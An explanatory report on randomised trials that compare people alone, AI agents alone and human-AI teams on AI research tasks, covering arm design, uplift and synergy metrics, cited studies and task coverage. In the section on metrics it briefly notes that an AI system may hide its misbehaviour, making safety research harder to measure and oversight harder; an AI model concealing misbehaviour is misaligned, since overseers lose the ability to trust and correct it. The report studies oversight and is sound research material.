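# Randomised trials comparing humans, AI systems and human-AI teams on AI research

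## What these trials compare and why they were proposed

Randomised trials of AI research compare what people working alone, AI systems working alone and people working with AI achieve on the same research tasks. AI research here means developing and improving AI systems, from the first idea through experiments and engineering to the analysis of results, and it includes research on making those systems safe. The leading AI companies aim to automate this work. These trials are one way to find out how close they are, and whether people still add anything once an AI system can do a task by itself. Trials with all three groups are rare, so most of the evidence comes from experiments with two of them, from tests that compare AI systems with human scores, and from studies of other kinds of work.

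Suppose the task is to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that further trains an existing AI model on a smaller, more specialised set of data. One group of engineers gets eight hours to make the script faster without AI help. A second group gets the same script and the same amount of time, plus an AI system to work with. In the third group, an AI system receives the script and instructions and works alone until its budget runs out. The experimenters then run every version of the script, check that it still trains the model properly and record how long it takes.

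The task comes from *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. All participants had AI help, and the pilot randomly assigned each of them to work with either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, both made by Anthropic. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to reach what people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This compares two models used by people, so it can't show what the engineers would have managed without AI, or what Fable 5 would have managed without the engineers.

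Experimenters randomly assign people, tasks or attempts to conditions called arms. In the human-only arm, people work without AI. In the AI-only arm, the AI works without human input after the start. In the human-AI arm, people work with AI under collaboration rules set in advance, which specify whether a person may review the AI's output, redirect the AI, give it context or take over part of the job.

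The AI in these trials is normally an agent, a system that works through a task over many steps without waiting for a person. For example, it can write code, run it, read the error message and choose what to try next. A language model by itself only produces text. To act as an agent, it needs a scaffold, the software that supplies it with tools, memory and instructions. The same model can do much better or worse with a different scaffold, so the AI-only arm always tests the model and scaffold together.

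### Why chance decides who gets the AI

If the engineers could choose their own arm, the keen users of AI would choose AI, and they might also be faster programmers or know this sort of script better. If they then finished first, nobody could tell whether the AI or their own ability was the reason. Random assignment, by coin toss or computer, prevents this problem because skill and enthusiasm don't affect which arm a participant joins. With enough people, the arms start out alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure. Any difference at the end then comes from either the AI or chance, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance would plausibly produce.

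*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which sets out 33 guidelines for such trials, applies the same reasoning to workplaces. AI use and better performance may coincide in an organisation because motivated staff adopted AI first, or because the organisation made other changes at the same time. Records of who used AI and who did well are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

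Random assignment protects the comparison only if people accept the arm they are assigned. METR ran into this problem in its trials of software developers working with and without AI. The first, on data from February to June 2025, found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by 20%. METR began a new experiment with a larger pool in August 2025, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they no longer trust its data to measure the current effect. A growing number of developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. If AI helps those developers most, their absence makes the measured speed-up too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who volunteered, and it could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

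An AI-only arm avoids these recruitment problems because an agent can attempt every task many times and does not drop out. This arm also falls outside the usual definition, because the guidelines cover trials that randomise human participants to different conditions of access to AI. To make its results comparable with people's, researchers have to rely chiefly on giving the agent the same tasks and scoring its work in the same way.

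### The stages of AI research

The idea of regularly running all three arms on AI research as a measurement comes from *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (March 2026), by Alan Chan, Ranay Padarath, Joe Kwon, Hilary Greaves and Markus Anderljung. The paper divides AI research into four stages. First, researchers come up with ideas and decide which are worth pursuing. They then design experiments to test them, which in practice means writing and debugging code and collecting or generating data. Next, they run the experiments. A small one may only require starting a program, but a large training run spreads over many machines, and someone has to watch it for signs of failure and intervene immediately. Finally, they analyse the results, which suggest the next ideas.

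AI is used more in some of these stages than in others. Coding agents are widely used in the design stage, and AI systems already help with analysis by drawing charts and finding patterns across runs. For choosing ideas, Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment from 2025 in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, and in some cases beat human experts. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, which developers use to compare AI systems. Chan and colleagues found little data on how well AI monitors and rescues large training runs.

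The fine-tuning script task tests the engineering part of AI research, as do most existing benchmarks. An engineer can make a given script faster without deciding whether the experiment is worth running, so a trial built only from such tasks provides little evidence about how well participants make that decision.

### The second of fourteen metrics

Chan and colleagues wanted data on the extent of automation and on two of its consequences. One is uneven progress. If AI speeds up research on making systems more capable more than it speeds up safety research, dangerous abilities could arrive before the safeguards against them. Safety is harder to measure, partly because an AI system may hide its misbehaviour, and they see this as a reason to expect uneven progress.

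The other consequence concerns oversight, which here means understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it, for example by reviewing AI-written code for errors. Oversight demand is how much oversight the process needs, and the oversight gap is that demand minus the oversight achieved. Automation could narrow the gap, since agents leave extensive logs and free researchers' time for checking. It could also widen the gap, since agents produce far more work to check and leave fewer people who know the code in detail.

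The paper proposes fourteen metrics to track these quantities. Five are experiments on AI systems, two are staff surveys, three draw on records of research as it happens (such as how researchers divide their hours), and four describe the organisation (such as the share of research spending that goes to computing). The three-arm trial is the second of the five experiments, which the paper calls "AI R&D Performance RCTs" (R&D is research and development, and an RCT is a randomised controlled trial).

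Researchers running such a trial should set the collaboration rules beforehand. They should report each arm's absolute performance as well as the gaps between arms, because a wide gap means something different when both arms hardly made the script faster than when both doubled its speed. The paper does not prescribe how to assign people or tasks to the arms.

Under the proposed interpretation, if the AI-only arm does best, that suggests greater automation potential, meaning how much of AI research AI systems could do without people, as distinct from how much they do now. If the human-AI arm does best, people still contribute something, and if the collaboration rules mostly had them overseeing the AI, the result also suggests remaining oversight demand. If people and AI instead split the task and worked side by side without interacting, the same score provides no information about oversight.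 A company could also include tasks from both safety research and capabilities research to see in which of them AI is improving faster.

### Cost and known weaknesses

Chan and colleagues rate the feasibility of these trials as moderate, compared with high for ordinary benchmarks and staff surveys. An organiser has to recruit participants skilled in machine learning or software, design standard collaboration rules, and run the AI-only and human-AI arms on matching sets of tasks. The main expense is paying the participants. At the $150 an hour that METR once paid its developers, a single eight-hour attempt at the fine-tuning script costs $1,200. With twenty people in each of the two arms that include people, one task would cost $48,000 before any computing.

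Some comparisons cost less than a randomised trial. Where a benchmark already has scores from human experts, adding an AI-only run costs almost nothing. A forum post, *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, suggests dropping the human-only arm, estimating how long each task would take a person without AI, and timing only people who have the latest AI. It estimates that 50 tasks of about an hour each would cost roughly $10,000 for every new model, and perhaps ten times that for experts in a field such as AI research. However, the whole result then depends on the estimated times, and nothing is randomised.

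The paper lists four limitations of its own metric:

- The trial inherits the faults of the benchmark tasks it uses. These are tidier and shorter than real research, and the results can shift with the set-up and the scaffold.
- Human performance is harder to reproduce than AI performance, and participants differ in skill, so a trial from one year may not compare well with a trial from the next.
- The gaps depend on how expert the people are. A novice and a senior researcher would leave an agent with very different amounts to add, so the report has to state the participants' level.
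- The gaps also depend on the choice of tasks. Long, ambiguous problems favour collaboration, and well-defined work that divides into parallel pieces favours agents on their own.

The last of these seems the most serious, because an organiser could produce almost any ranking of the arms by choosing the tasks. The paper proposes following the metric across many types of task. Its list omits the problem that spoiled METR's second developer experiment. As fewer people agree to work without AI, it gets harder to fill the human-only arm with typical researchers, whatever the tasks.

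The authors also expect some reluctance to publish the results. A company that sells AI agents may not want to announce that people working with AI far outperform its agents alone, and the opposite result could increase public worry about unemployment or an uncontrollable acceleration of AI progress.

### What the comparison adds to other evidence

An AI system's benchmark score is hard to interpret without a human score for comparison. METR (2026), in a July note proposing a way to compare human and AI research per dollar spent, observes that most benchmarks of AI research give no human baseline, or only one at eight or forty hours. RE-Bench, from 2024, included a human baseline, though the models it tested are now of historical interest. For METR's report on it, 61 machine-learning experts made 71 attempts at seven research tasks under conditions equivalent to those for the agents. The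 reasoning was that agents that do significantly worse than experts with equal resources probably cannot automate the experts' work. But an agent that beats experts on seven compact tasks may still fail at the rest of the job. RE-Bench also had no arm in which humans worked with AI.

Benchmarks also become less useful as AI systems improve, because a test can't separate the best systems once they all score near the maximum. Chan and colleagues point out in an online summary, also titled *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, that this has happened quickly even to tests built to avoid it. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities had become harder to measure. Trials that use the same tasks have the same problem, because if humans, AI systems and human-AI teams all solve every task, the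 results will show no difference between them, even if people might still contribute to harder work.

A two-arm uplift study compares people with AI to people without it. Uplift here means the human-AI result minus the human-only result, or the equivalent ratio of times. Usage varies, and according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, OpenAI has applied the term to improvements from one model version to the next. Imagine that engineers alone cut the script's running time by 20% and engineers with AI cut it by 50%. The AI helped, but two arms cannot show whether the engineers improved on what an agent would have done alone. If the agent alone would have managed only 10%, they did; if it would have reached 50%, they added nothing to the final speed; and if it would have reached 60%, they made the result worse.

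Such losses are common in other fields. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people supervise AI, summarises a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. The combination usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger than the people, and better than either alone when the people were stronger. The average loss disappeared among studies from 2022 and 2023, and the experiments predate today's agents, so the size of the effect may not carry over to AI research now. The review is still a good reason not to assume that a person working with an AI will do at least as well as the AI alone.

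Staff surveys cover researchers' actual work in all its stages, which trials leave out, and they are easy to repeat. But they record impressions. A survey of 349 technical workers that METR published in May 2026 found a median self-reported gain of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work, though METR gave reasons to doubt the size of the gain. In its July note, METR cites a self-reported figure of around four times from Anthropic's documentation for its model Mythos Preview, with a similar warning. People may overrate a new tool or underrate one they have grown used to. Chan and colleagues note that surveys can also miss a gain entirely, because researchers stop counting a task as part of their job once AI has taken it over.

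## Defining the three arms and the differences between them

An AI-only score can measure different things in different trials. In one trial, an engineer may have spent a month preparing the agent for the task, while in another the agent got only a page of instructions. Researchers have just as much choice in how they set up the human-only and human-AI team arms, and these choices affect every difference between the arms.

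### The AI-only arm

Even in the AI-only arm, people do a lot of work before the start. The forum post *Cyborg evals* notes in a footnote that somebody has to prompt the AI and build its scaffold, and that this person sometimes keeps improving the scaffold after watching it fail. In the post's example, an engineer built a custom scaffold before Anthropic had teams of Opus 4.6 agents write a compiler and "(mostly) walked away".

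In the fine-tuning task from the previous section, the same thing would happen if an engineer who had already sped up the script wrote a prompt telling the agent to look at the data loading first. The agent would then get credit for the engineer's diagnosis. Organisers can avoid this by giving the agent the same instruction sheet as the human participants, and by building the scaffold on other tasks and freezing it before the trial. A scaffold that works for hundreds of tasks can reasonably count as part of the AI, but one tuned for this particular script is closer to human help, and the trial's report should at least state the hours spent on it.

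Restarts cause a similar problem during the run. Restarting the agent after a machine crash adds nothing to its ability, but a person who restarts it because they see it heading for a dead end is steering it. To avoid this, software can handle the restarts, on conditions the organisers wrote down beforehand.

Picking the best of several attempts can greatly change the result. An agent that succeeds in 30% of its attempts at a task has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of at least one success in five independent attempts. Which figure to report depends on whether the agent can tell which attempt succeeded. An agent working on the script can time all five versions and submit the fastest, so 83% is fair if all five attempts count towards its budget. It has no such test for choosing among five research proposals. If the researchers choose the best proposal, their judgement becomes part of the AI-only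 result. If they grade all five and report the highest grade, they credit the agent with a choice it didn't make.

### The human-only arm

The human-only arm can easily ban chatbots and coding agents, but it is harder to decide on code editors that autocomplete lines and search engines that put an AI-written answer above the links. Banning web search altogether would settle the search question, but programmers relied on search long before language models, so the arm would test people with worse tools than they had in 2020. A workable rule allows ordinary search, documentation and debugging tools, bans anything that generates code or answers, and lists the borderline products by name.

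Engineers have also changed, because many now depend on AI. *Cyborg evals* argues that those who don't are becoming scarce, and gives the hypothetical example of a task that took people eight hours without AI in 2024 and would take them twenty now. The post has no measurements to support those figures, and the real loss could be much smaller. Recruiting engineers who have never used AI would avoid the problem, but few professionals qualify, and they are not typical of the people whose work AI is changing.

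A human-only arm in 2026 therefore mostly contains people who normally use AI and have to work without it for the day. It can show what would happen if AI tools disappeared tomorrow, but not how much AI has added since 2022. To measure that, an organiser would need timings from around 2022 on the same tasks.

### Four sets of collaboration rules

Organisers have to decide how many people and agents work together in the human-AI arm and what the people may do. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026), a review of 53 experimental papers, found a strong preference for teams of one person and one AI system. The AI systems were more likely than the people to advise others, and the people were more likely to manage. But *Same Team Label, Different Evidence* (2026), an audit of this research, found that "team" can also mean a group of peers with a chatbot, a classroom or a hospital's clinical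 workflow. Pooling such studies would mix teams that have one person with teams that include a whole department.

Under the narrowest rules for a team of one engineer and one agent, the engineer can only review the agent's finished script and accept it, correct it or throw it out. If the team scores higher than the AI-only arm, that is direct evidence that the agent's work needs human oversight. Equal scores are harder to interpret, because the agent may have made no mistakes or the engineer may have missed them.

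Advice from an AI can also make people perform worse. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reanalysed an older experiment with 1,621 people. Some of them saw an AI's answer and explanation but could not discuss them with the AI. Their gains came almost entirely from accepting the AI's answer when it was right. On every question the AI got wrong, they did worse than people working alone. Reviewing code is different because an engineer can run it, but the same deference would let an agent's mistakes through.

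Under steering rules, the engineer can interrupt the agent, give it context and redirect it, but can't write any code. For example, an engineer might notice that the agent has spent an hour on a step that takes up 2% of the script's running time. A higher score than the AI-only arm's then shows that human direction helped. However, the engineer may just know facts that the agent's instructions left out, such as which graphics card the script will run on. A better prompt would then have produced the same gain, so the engineer and the agent should start with the same information.

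Free collaboration, in which people use the AI however they like, is closest to how engineers work, so it gives the most realistic estimate of uplift. It also makes the uplift hardest to explain, because one engineer may hand the whole job to the agent while another writes most of the code by hand. In a January note, METR (2026) says that to work out a speed-up, researchers would have to record how long people spend prompting, waiting for output, checking it and writing code themselves. Collecting this data takes detailed logs or screen recordings.

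Results from pairing one engineer with one agent may also not apply to a research group. In *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026), a participant called AI "a multiplier for personal work, not team work". The paper hypothesises that members of a group each build up a private context with their own model, and that the group then can't evaluate their work as fast as they produce it. A trial of engineers working without other engineers could not test this.

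The remaining option is for people and AI to work in parallel without interacting. The Max Planck Society, in *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, describes a study combining more than 40,000 diagnoses that people and AI made independently for over 2,100 realistic cases. The combined diagnoses were significantly more accurate than those of medical professionals or AI systems alone, because people and AI made different errors that cancelled each other out.

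Experimenters can combine a person's diagnosis with an AI's, but with two scripts they can only run both and keep the faster one. A parallel team like this never does worse than its better member on any task, and its average over many tasks will usually be better than either member's, even though neither helped the other. Such a result shows that people and AI succeed on different tasks, but it is not evidence about oversight. A second AI agent might also have been as useful as the engineer, so the fair comparison is with the better of two AI attempts.

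### Four differences between three scores

Let H, A and T be the average scores of the human-only, AI-only and human-AI arms, with T for "team" and higher scores better. The differences are:

- uplift = T − H
- AI-only minus human-only = A − H
- human contribution = T − A
- synergy = T − max(H, A), where max(H, A) is the larger of the two

When a trial measures how long a task takes, a ratio is often easier to read than a difference. If engineers need eight hours without AI and five with it, the uplift is 8/5, or 1.6-fold.

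Uplift (T − H) is the sum of the AI's lead over people (A − H) and the human contribution (T − A). A large uplift can therefore come entirely from the AI's lead, even if people add nothing to the AI's score or lower it. Synergy is the smaller of uplift and the human contribution, because it compares the team with the better of people alone and the AI alone. When the AI outscores people, synergy equals the human contribution.

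If engineers are out of practice at working without AI, the human baseline H falls, so uplift and the AI's lead both rise even though no AI system has improved. The formula for human contribution doesn't include H, so the lower baseline doesn't change it directly. Engineers who have lost skills may also add less to a team, but that is a real fact about today's teams, and the trial should measure it.

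Terms vary between authors. *Cyborg evals* calls the human contribution the "cyborg gap", and some researchers use "synergy" for what this report calls uplift, so it is worth checking which two scores a paper subtracted.

### How the mix of tasks changes the answer

In a hypothetical trial, half the tasks are well-defined, such as speeding up the script, and half are ambiguous, such as finding out why a model behaves oddly.

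| | Well-defined tasks | Ambiguous tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only (H) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| AI-only (A) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Human-AI (T) | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Uplift | +0.26 | +0.06 | +0.16 |
| AI-only minus human-only | +0.30 | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| Human contribution | −0.04 | +0.16 | +0.06 |
| Synergy | −0.04 | +0.06 | +0.06 from the overall scores, +0.01 as the average of the two types |

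Adding people to the AI makes results slightly worse on well-defined tasks and considerably better on ambiguous ones, although the last column shows only a small overall benefit. A laboratory with these results should leave the well-defined tasks to the AI and give the ambiguous ones to teams. Its average would be (0.80 + 0.56)/2 = 0.68, compared with 0.66 from using teams for everything, and it would free people from half of the work.

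The overall human contribution also depends on the mix of tasks the organiser chose. If w is the share of well-defined tasks, the human contribution is 0.16 − 0.20w, which is zero when 80% of the tasks are well-defined and negative above that. A trial that includes only well-defined engineering tasks could therefore find that people add nothing, even if they add a lot to other kinds of research work.

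Synergy has two values in the table because the team can be compared with the better solo arm overall or with the better solo arm on each type of task. Overall, the better solo arm is the AI, which scores 0.60. By type, it is the AI on well-defined tasks and people on ambiguous ones, which gives a baseline of (0.80 + 0.50)/2 = 0.65. In general, dividing the tasks more finely can lower the measured synergy but never raise it. The other three differences are the same either way, because they involve only subtraction.

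The gain from teamwork is +0.06 if a manager has to choose one arrangement for all the work, and +0.01 if the manager can sort tasks by type before assigning them.

Choosing the better party separately on each single task distorts the comparison, because luck inflates that party's score. Suppose that people and the AI each succeed at any given task half the time, purely by chance. If an experimenter looks at one attempt from each and picks the better one afterwards, the "better party" will succeed 75% of the time, although neither has an ability above 50%. A good team would then seem to have negative synergy. Organisers should choose the task types before the trial and collect enough attempts within each type for luck to average out.

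### When combinations have beaten the better party

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the review of 106 experiments mentioned in the previous section. Every experiment reported scores for humans alone, AI alone and the two working together. Most of the experiments tested older kinds of AI, so the results are dated.

The review converts results measured on different scales to Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. Across 370 such effects, human-AI combinations showed uplift on average, scoring 0.64 higher than people alone. They did not show synergy on average, because they scored 0.23 lower (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the better of the human or the AI working alone.

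Synergy differed by type of task. It was −0.27 in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, and +0.19 in creation tasks, where they produced something open-ended such as a text or an image. The creation estimate comes from only 34 effects and its interval (−0.09 to +0.48) includes zero, but the difference between the two types was statistically significant. AI research involves both types, such as choosing which of two ideas to test (decision) and writing the code for the test (creation).

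Who was better alone mattered even more. Synergy was +0.46 where people outperformed the AI and −0.54 where the AI outperformed people. Two tasks from one experiment illustrate this. Both used the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and people with the AI 69%, four points below the AI alone. In classifying birds, people alone scored 81% and people with the AI 90%, better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who know a task well also know when to overrule the AI. A person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems in the review, so this judgement affected nearly every result.

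Later evidence goes against the idea that newer AI is easier to work with, which could have explained why the review's newest studies showed no average loss. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI under a preregistered plan. By 26 October 2026 the collection held 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. Uplift was +0.53. Among the 171 effects from experiments that also tested the AI alone, synergy was −0.35, and it was still −0.20 with outlying experiments removed.

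These averages combine experiments with very different results, and the peer-reviewed papers in the collection probably tested models much older than the newest ones. *AutoAnalysis* also found higher synergy where people and AI divided the work into separate sub-tasks. This comparison is exploratory, since experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways, but it fits the invented example above, in which the best arrangement used the AI alone for some tasks and teams for others.

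The design of the experiments may explain part of the losses. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 review. The typical study gave people one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right, so they had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Only ten papers included such feedback. Synergy was +0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. When the AI also explained its answers, synergy was +0.3 with feedback and −0.31 without it, a wider gap.

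None of the 74 papers varied feedback experimentally, so Berger and colleagues treat the result as tentative. An engineer who can run the AI's code gets feedback within minutes, so engineering might favour teams more than most of these experiments did. Someone who asks an AI which research direction to pursue may wait months to find out whether the answer was good.

Riedl and Weidmann report more encouraging results for people who can converse with the AI. Their main data come from ChatBench, an existing dataset in which 667 people answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics or moral reasoning, drawn from a set of 396. Each person answered three questions alone and then nine with a randomly assigned model, either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, both from 2024.

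People alone got 55.5% right, GPT-4o alone 71% and Llama alone 39%. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16. The estimates in an earlier version of their paper were 29 and 23 points. They call these gains synergy, but here they count as uplift because they are measured against people alone. Everyone worked alone first and with AI afterwards, so learning or fatigue could have affected the comparison, but a check for both did not change the main results.

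Adding the gains to 55.5% puts the teams at about 80% with GPT-4o and 72% with Llama, which gives rough values for the other differences. With GPT-4o, the human contribution and the synergy are both about 9 points. With Llama, the human contribution is about 33 points and the synergy about 16. The weaker model gives a smaller uplift but a much larger human contribution. A trial that uses an older model will therefore tend to overstate how much people add to a current one.

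Some of the gain seems to come from the conversation itself. Riedl and Weidmann found that, on questions the person and the model would each probably have got wrong alone, teams did 4.6 points better than they would have by always following whichever partner was more likely to get each question right. This baseline is stricter than either partner's average, and it largely avoids the problem of luck described above because it uses estimated probabilities instead of single attempts.

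The study also found only a moderate correlation, 0.34, between how well people did alone and how well they did with AI. If that holds for research, the engineers who do best in the human-only arm will not always do best with an agent. But the study used multiple-choice questions, which are very different from AI research, and strong participants had little room to improve because scores could not exceed 100%.

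### How the human contribution to chess shrank

Chess offers a longer record, because people, programs and teams of both have played the same game for decades. According to *Cyborg evals*, the best program and the best people were about equal in 1997, and programs were ahead by 2005. From 2005 to 2007, a person with a program still beat a program alone. Whether this was true between 2010 and 2017 is disputed. The post puts the end of the teams' advantage at 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaZero appeared. On these dates, A − H turned positive years before T − A fell to zero, so researchers may still be useful on a task where an AI outperforms them.

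Another forum post, *Cyborg Periods*, generalises from such cases. According to the post, a field starts in a human period, passes through a cyborg period in which teams beat both people and AI, and may end in an AI period in which people add nothing or do harm. The post puts chess in the AI period. A commenter objected, citing a discussion according to which teams still beat programs in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and can consult a program. Someone replied that part of that evidence dated from 2016, and that program ratings can't settle the question because they come from tournaments where all programs run on the same hardware. Most games at this level also end in draws, so few results could show a human contribution.

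A team can do worse than its program if the person doesn't know when to leave the program alone, although one commenter argued that it can't, since the person can always play the program's move. Another comment describes an adviser who is much worse than the AI in 99.9% of cases, when nobody can reliably pick out the other 0.1%. Listening to such an adviser lowers the result on average. People in the hotel-review experiment had a milder form of this problem, lowering the AI's 73% to 69%.

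That comment also suggests thinking about the periods in terms of money. In a cyborg period, the best way to split $1,000 for a project gives something to both people and AI. In an AI period, the best split gives all of it to the AI. A trial of AI research would therefore compare the human-AI arm with an AI that can spend the engineer's wages on extra computing. An engineer who improves on a cheap AI run might not improve on one that costs as much as the engineer and the AI together.

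### When people will not work without AI

METR (2026) lists several ways to keep a human-only arm when developers are reluctant to join it. These include running shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, and assigning fixed tasks instead of letting developers choose their own. Fixed tasks prevent developers from withholding tasks they would hate to do without AI, but the trial still needs people who agree to work without it.

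*Cyborg evals* proposes dropping the human-only arm and comparing two groups on the same tasks, one working with the current model and the other with its successor. METR's pilot with Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 had this design. Because everyone gets an AI system, nobody has to give up their usual way of working, and it no longer matters if engineers have lost the habit of coding without AI.

A trial that compares people using an old model with people using a new one measures the change in uplift. If T₁ is the score with the old model, T₂ the score with the new one, and H the score of people working without AI, the change is (T₂ − H) − (T₁ − H), which equals T₂ − T₁. H cancels out, so the trial doesn't need a human-only arm, but without one it can't measure the uplift from either model. If the two groups score the same, both models may help a great deal or neither may help at all.

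The results of a series of such trials could be multiplied together. If people work 1.8 times as fast with one model as with its predecessor, and 1.5 times as fast again with the next model, the total speedup over the first model is 2.7 times. This assumes that the people in each trial are comparable and that the tasks stay hard enough to show differences between the models. Estimating the speedup over working without AI also requires a trial that compared the oldest model with no AI.

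The choice of tasks can bias the result in either direction. AI companies have good reason to train a new model on the kinds of work engineers already do, so tasks taken from that work may exaggerate the model's general usefulness. But engineers with a better model also take on jobs they would not have tried before, and a fixed task leaves these out. In its May 2026 note *Task Substitution and Uplift*, METR distinguishes uplift on old tasks, uplift on new tasks and uplift in the value of the work, and finds that the three can differ substantially. Comparing two models on one old task measures only uplift on old tasks. Participants may also have more practice with one model, which would explain part of the difference.

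Comparing team scores for an old and a new model also cannot show whether people still contribute, because it leaves out how each model scores alone. Suppose the old model scores 0.40 alone and 0.60 with a person, while the new one scores 0.75 alone and 0.74 with a person. The team score rises by 0.14, but the human contribution falls from +0.20 to −0.01.

Running both models alone on the same tasks would reveal it, and would add computing costs but not require recruiting anybody. *Cyborg evals* suggests tracking the AI-only score as a percentage of the human-AI score from one model to the next. In this example it rises from 67% to 101%. Once it reaches 100% on tasks hard enough to leave room for improvement, people no longer raise the score on that kind of work.

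## Choosing tasks and judging how much of AI research they cover

Scores from all three arms apply only to the kinds of work in the trial. Task coverage is the share and kinds of real AI research work that a trial's tasks represent. Early test designers paid little attention to task coverage. *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Epoch AI, 2024) describes groups building tests piecemeal from tasks that intuitively seemed relevant.

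### From a list of activities to a set of tasks

The organiser first needs a list of the tasks AI researchers do. Economists who study automation use O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 jobs in the US economy, but its entries are too broad. One entry for computer scientists is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which describes almost anything an AI engineer does. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists over sixty more specific tasks in six categories: deciding what to work on, designing research, building code and datasets, running training and other systems, analysing results, and communicating. Unlike the four stages of Chan and colleagues, this list includes communication and puts decisions in their own category.

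Epoch AI split a task whenever AI seemed likely to take over its parts at very different times. The same rule suits a trial, because if "running experiments" includes both starting a small job and fixing a large one that is failing, the average score won't show how well participants did at either.

The next step is to estimate how many hours researchers spend on each activity. The number of tasks listed under an activity doesn't show how much time it takes. *The O\*NET Work-Activity Taxonomy for Knowledge Work Agents* sorts O\*NET's task statements into 18 activities, with 1,732 statements under analysis and 963 under inspection, but warns that these counts are not labour-market weights. Work diaries and time-tracking software, which Chan and colleagues propose as a separate metric, are better sources.

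Records of what AI agents do are a poor substitute for data on how researchers spend their time. For *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI sorted the text its coding agents produced into Epoch AI's categories and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of it. That shows where researchers use agents, but the same researchers may spend many hours planning without one.

The hours should also come from people who do the job. Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, a critique of METR's best-known benchmark, cites a check in which METR's engineers fixed problems in METR's own code 5 to 18 times faster than outside contractors. An organiser who used the contractors' times would give such work far too much weight.

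The hours researchers spend on each task also change as they adopt AI. Suppose coding takes 50 of a team's 100 weekly hours, and AI cuts that to 10. Coding's share falls from 50% to 17% (10 of 60), so a trial that weights tasks by the new hours would give coding much less weight, even though it is the work AI has changed most. OpenAI expects this kind of shift, with the tasks that are hardest to automate taking up a growing share of researchers' effort. Organisers can avoid this by using either hours from a fixed year or estimates of how long the work would take without AI, and they can state which they chose.

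The time spent on an activity is also a crude measure of its importance. A bad decision about a large training run can waste months of computing, far more than is usually lost in a bad hour of debugging. Nobody has a good way to measure the value of each activity, but senior researchers could divide 100 points among the six categories by importance, and the organiser could report the results weighted by hours and by points.

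It is better to sample tasks by drawing random hours from the team's work records and building each task from whatever the researcher was doing at the time, with a minimum number of tasks from each category. A random draw from a list of completed jobs gives a ten-minute fix the same chance of being selected as a three-week project, which takes 720 times as long.

Some of these hours will not make usable tasks, perhaps because the work was confidential or depended on conversations with colleagues. If organisers replace enough of them with tidier tasks, the sample will resemble an ordinary benchmark. They should instead keep the unusable hours in the count and report them publicly as work not covered by the trial, with the reason for each.

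### Which parts of the work have usable tasks

The percentages in this table are invented, but the pattern follows the supply of existing tests.

| Activity | Share of research hours | Share that usable tasks represent | Mostly left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding | 10% | 0% | Setting an agenda, ending projects |
| Designing | 15% | 3% | Ideas that nobody has tested |
| Building | 30% | 24% | Changes to huge private codebases |
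| Running | 20% | 4% | Rescuing large training runs |
| Analysing | 15% | 9% | Open questions about odd results |
| Communicating | 10% | 0% | Coordinating people and projects |
| Total | 100% | 40% | |

Far more benchmarks cover building than any other part of AI research. Chan and colleagues list several, including SWE-bench, which uses real software problems; MLE-bench, which uses machine-learning competitions; and PaperBench, which asks agents to reproduce published papers. RE-Bench adds tasks in model training and optimisation. Chan and colleagues call for more tests of generating and choosing ideas, and more on safety.

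A trial can test the choice between two ideas if somebody has already tried both, because the organiser then knows which one worked. But research leaders mostly choose among ideas that nobody has tried. Setting an agenda is even harder to test, since it may take years to find out whether the agenda was good. Participants could write proposals for experts to rate, but there would be no results to check the ratings against.

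For large training runs, an organiser could replay records of a failed run and ask participants to spot the problem. This would test whether they notice the fault but not whether their remedy works, because they can't change a recorded run. A small live run with planted faults would test the remedy, although a run on a few machines may not fail in the same ways as one on thousands.

Existing tests include hardly any coordination. Epoch AI contrasts fine-tuning a small language model with coordinating five projects at once in a million-line codebase, without a clear criterion for success. A trial that gives each participant one separate task excludes the second kind of work.

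### What a trial with 40% coverage can show

Suppose a trial has the coverage in the table, so its tasks represent 40% of all research hours. The AI wins a kind of task if it does at least as well alone as people do with or without it. If it wins on 90% of the hours that the tasks represent, it wins on 0.40 × 0.90 = 36% of all research hours. The trial provides no information about the 60% of hours that its tasks don't represent, so the AI's share of all hours could be anywhere from 36%, if it would lose on all of those, to 96%, if it would win on all of them.

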